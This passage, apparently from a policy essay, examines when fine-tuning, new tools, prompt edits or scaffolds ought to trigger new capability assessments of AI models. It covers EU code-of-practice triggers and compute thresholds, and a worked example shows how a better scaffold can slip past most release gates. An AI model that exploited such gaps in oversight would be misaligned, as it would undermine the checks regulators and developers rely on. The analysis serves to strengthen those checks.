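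Congress may not act soon. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects to improve when Democrats take control in January 2027, though the White House may resist.

### When a change needs a new assessment

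A developer that changes the training objective and retrains gets new weights and should treat the result as a new model. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and even a short run can bring out a lot of capability, so the old test results no longer describe the system. A new tool doesn't change the weights but can add a capability the model lacks. Prompts are harder to gate because companies edit them constantly and can't run a full assessment each time. They could run a short set of tests after every edit, then a full assessment if any score rose by more than an agreed amount. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points without changing the weights, a rise that would surely have triggered a full assessment.

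The EU's code of practice comes close to this. Companies that sign it agree to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, compute, user access or new tools. They must also update their safety report when more training, extra tools or more computation per answer undermines its conclusions and, in most cases, at least every six months for their most capable models. If a company makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. The code therefore gates designed changes, but only for companies that have signed it.

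The rules are much looser for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, such a company takes on a model provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25. None of the improvements in the survey by Davidson and colleagues would have reached the one-third threshold, because each took less than a tenth as much compute to set up as pretraining. A scaffold that needs no training counts as zero compute, however much it improves the model's performance.

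An original developer that still hosts the model has some control over what customers build with it. The developer can limit how many requests they send, watch for dangerous uses, refuse to carry hidden reasoning from one request to the next, or withdraw the model. But it may not know that a customer has written a better scaffold, and its own testers may not have had time to find one. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about testing that model, warns that users with more time and newer techniques may bring out dangerous abilities that outside evaluators with limited access missed.

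Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses these controls too. It can't recall the copies, see how people use them or add a filter that users can't remove. The researchers who found Olmo's two opening tokens didn't need the Allen Institute's permission. For open-weight models, the gate before release has to cover every prompt, tool and fine-tune that anyone will invent later, which is a strong reason for a wide safety margin.

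### Two systems with the same score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations to a loss of 0.74. With the company's scaffold, the model completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. The company has promised not to release anything that scores above 40%. Six months later, two new systems each score 45%. One is the old model with a better scaffold. The other is the old scaffold with a new base model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations to a loss of 0.69.

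| Gate | Old model, better scaffold | New model, old scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| California's threshold of 10^26 | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| EU's threshold of 10^25 | The old model already exceeds it; the scaffold adds no compute | Applies before release |
| A common loss limit of 0.70 | Doesn't apply, because the loss is still 0.74 | Stops the company once the loss reaches 0.70 |
| A 60- to 90-day wait before research use | Doesn't apply, because no training has finished | Applies, if the model advances the frontier |
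| Capability test before release | The model passed six months ago | The model fails |
| Capability test every six months | The model fails, if testers use the new scaffold | The company has already tested it |

The two systems are equally dangerous by this test, but four gates could stop or delay the new model and only one could stop or delay the new scaffold. This is the opposite of what the third premise implies. Nobody can explain how the new weights score 45%, but the company has them and can decline to release them. The scaffold does not trigger most of the gates, even though a programmer could explain every line of it.

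How easily a company can gate the gains from a scaffold depends on who wrote the scaffold. If the company wrote it, the company can test it first and leave it switched off, which is easier than holding back a whole model. If a customer wrote it the day after a scheduled test, six months may pass before anyone tests the model with that scaffold. Once the company finds out, it can still restrict the customer's access or withdraw the model.

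With a safety margin, the company could have caught the problem at the original release. Under the scaling formula used earlier, an improvement worth 30 times the compute would raise a score of 20% to about 44%, which is over the company's limit. The company could have withheld the model or offered it only through its own servers. If it published the weights instead, a later test could show that the model now scores 45%, but the company could no longer cut off access to it.
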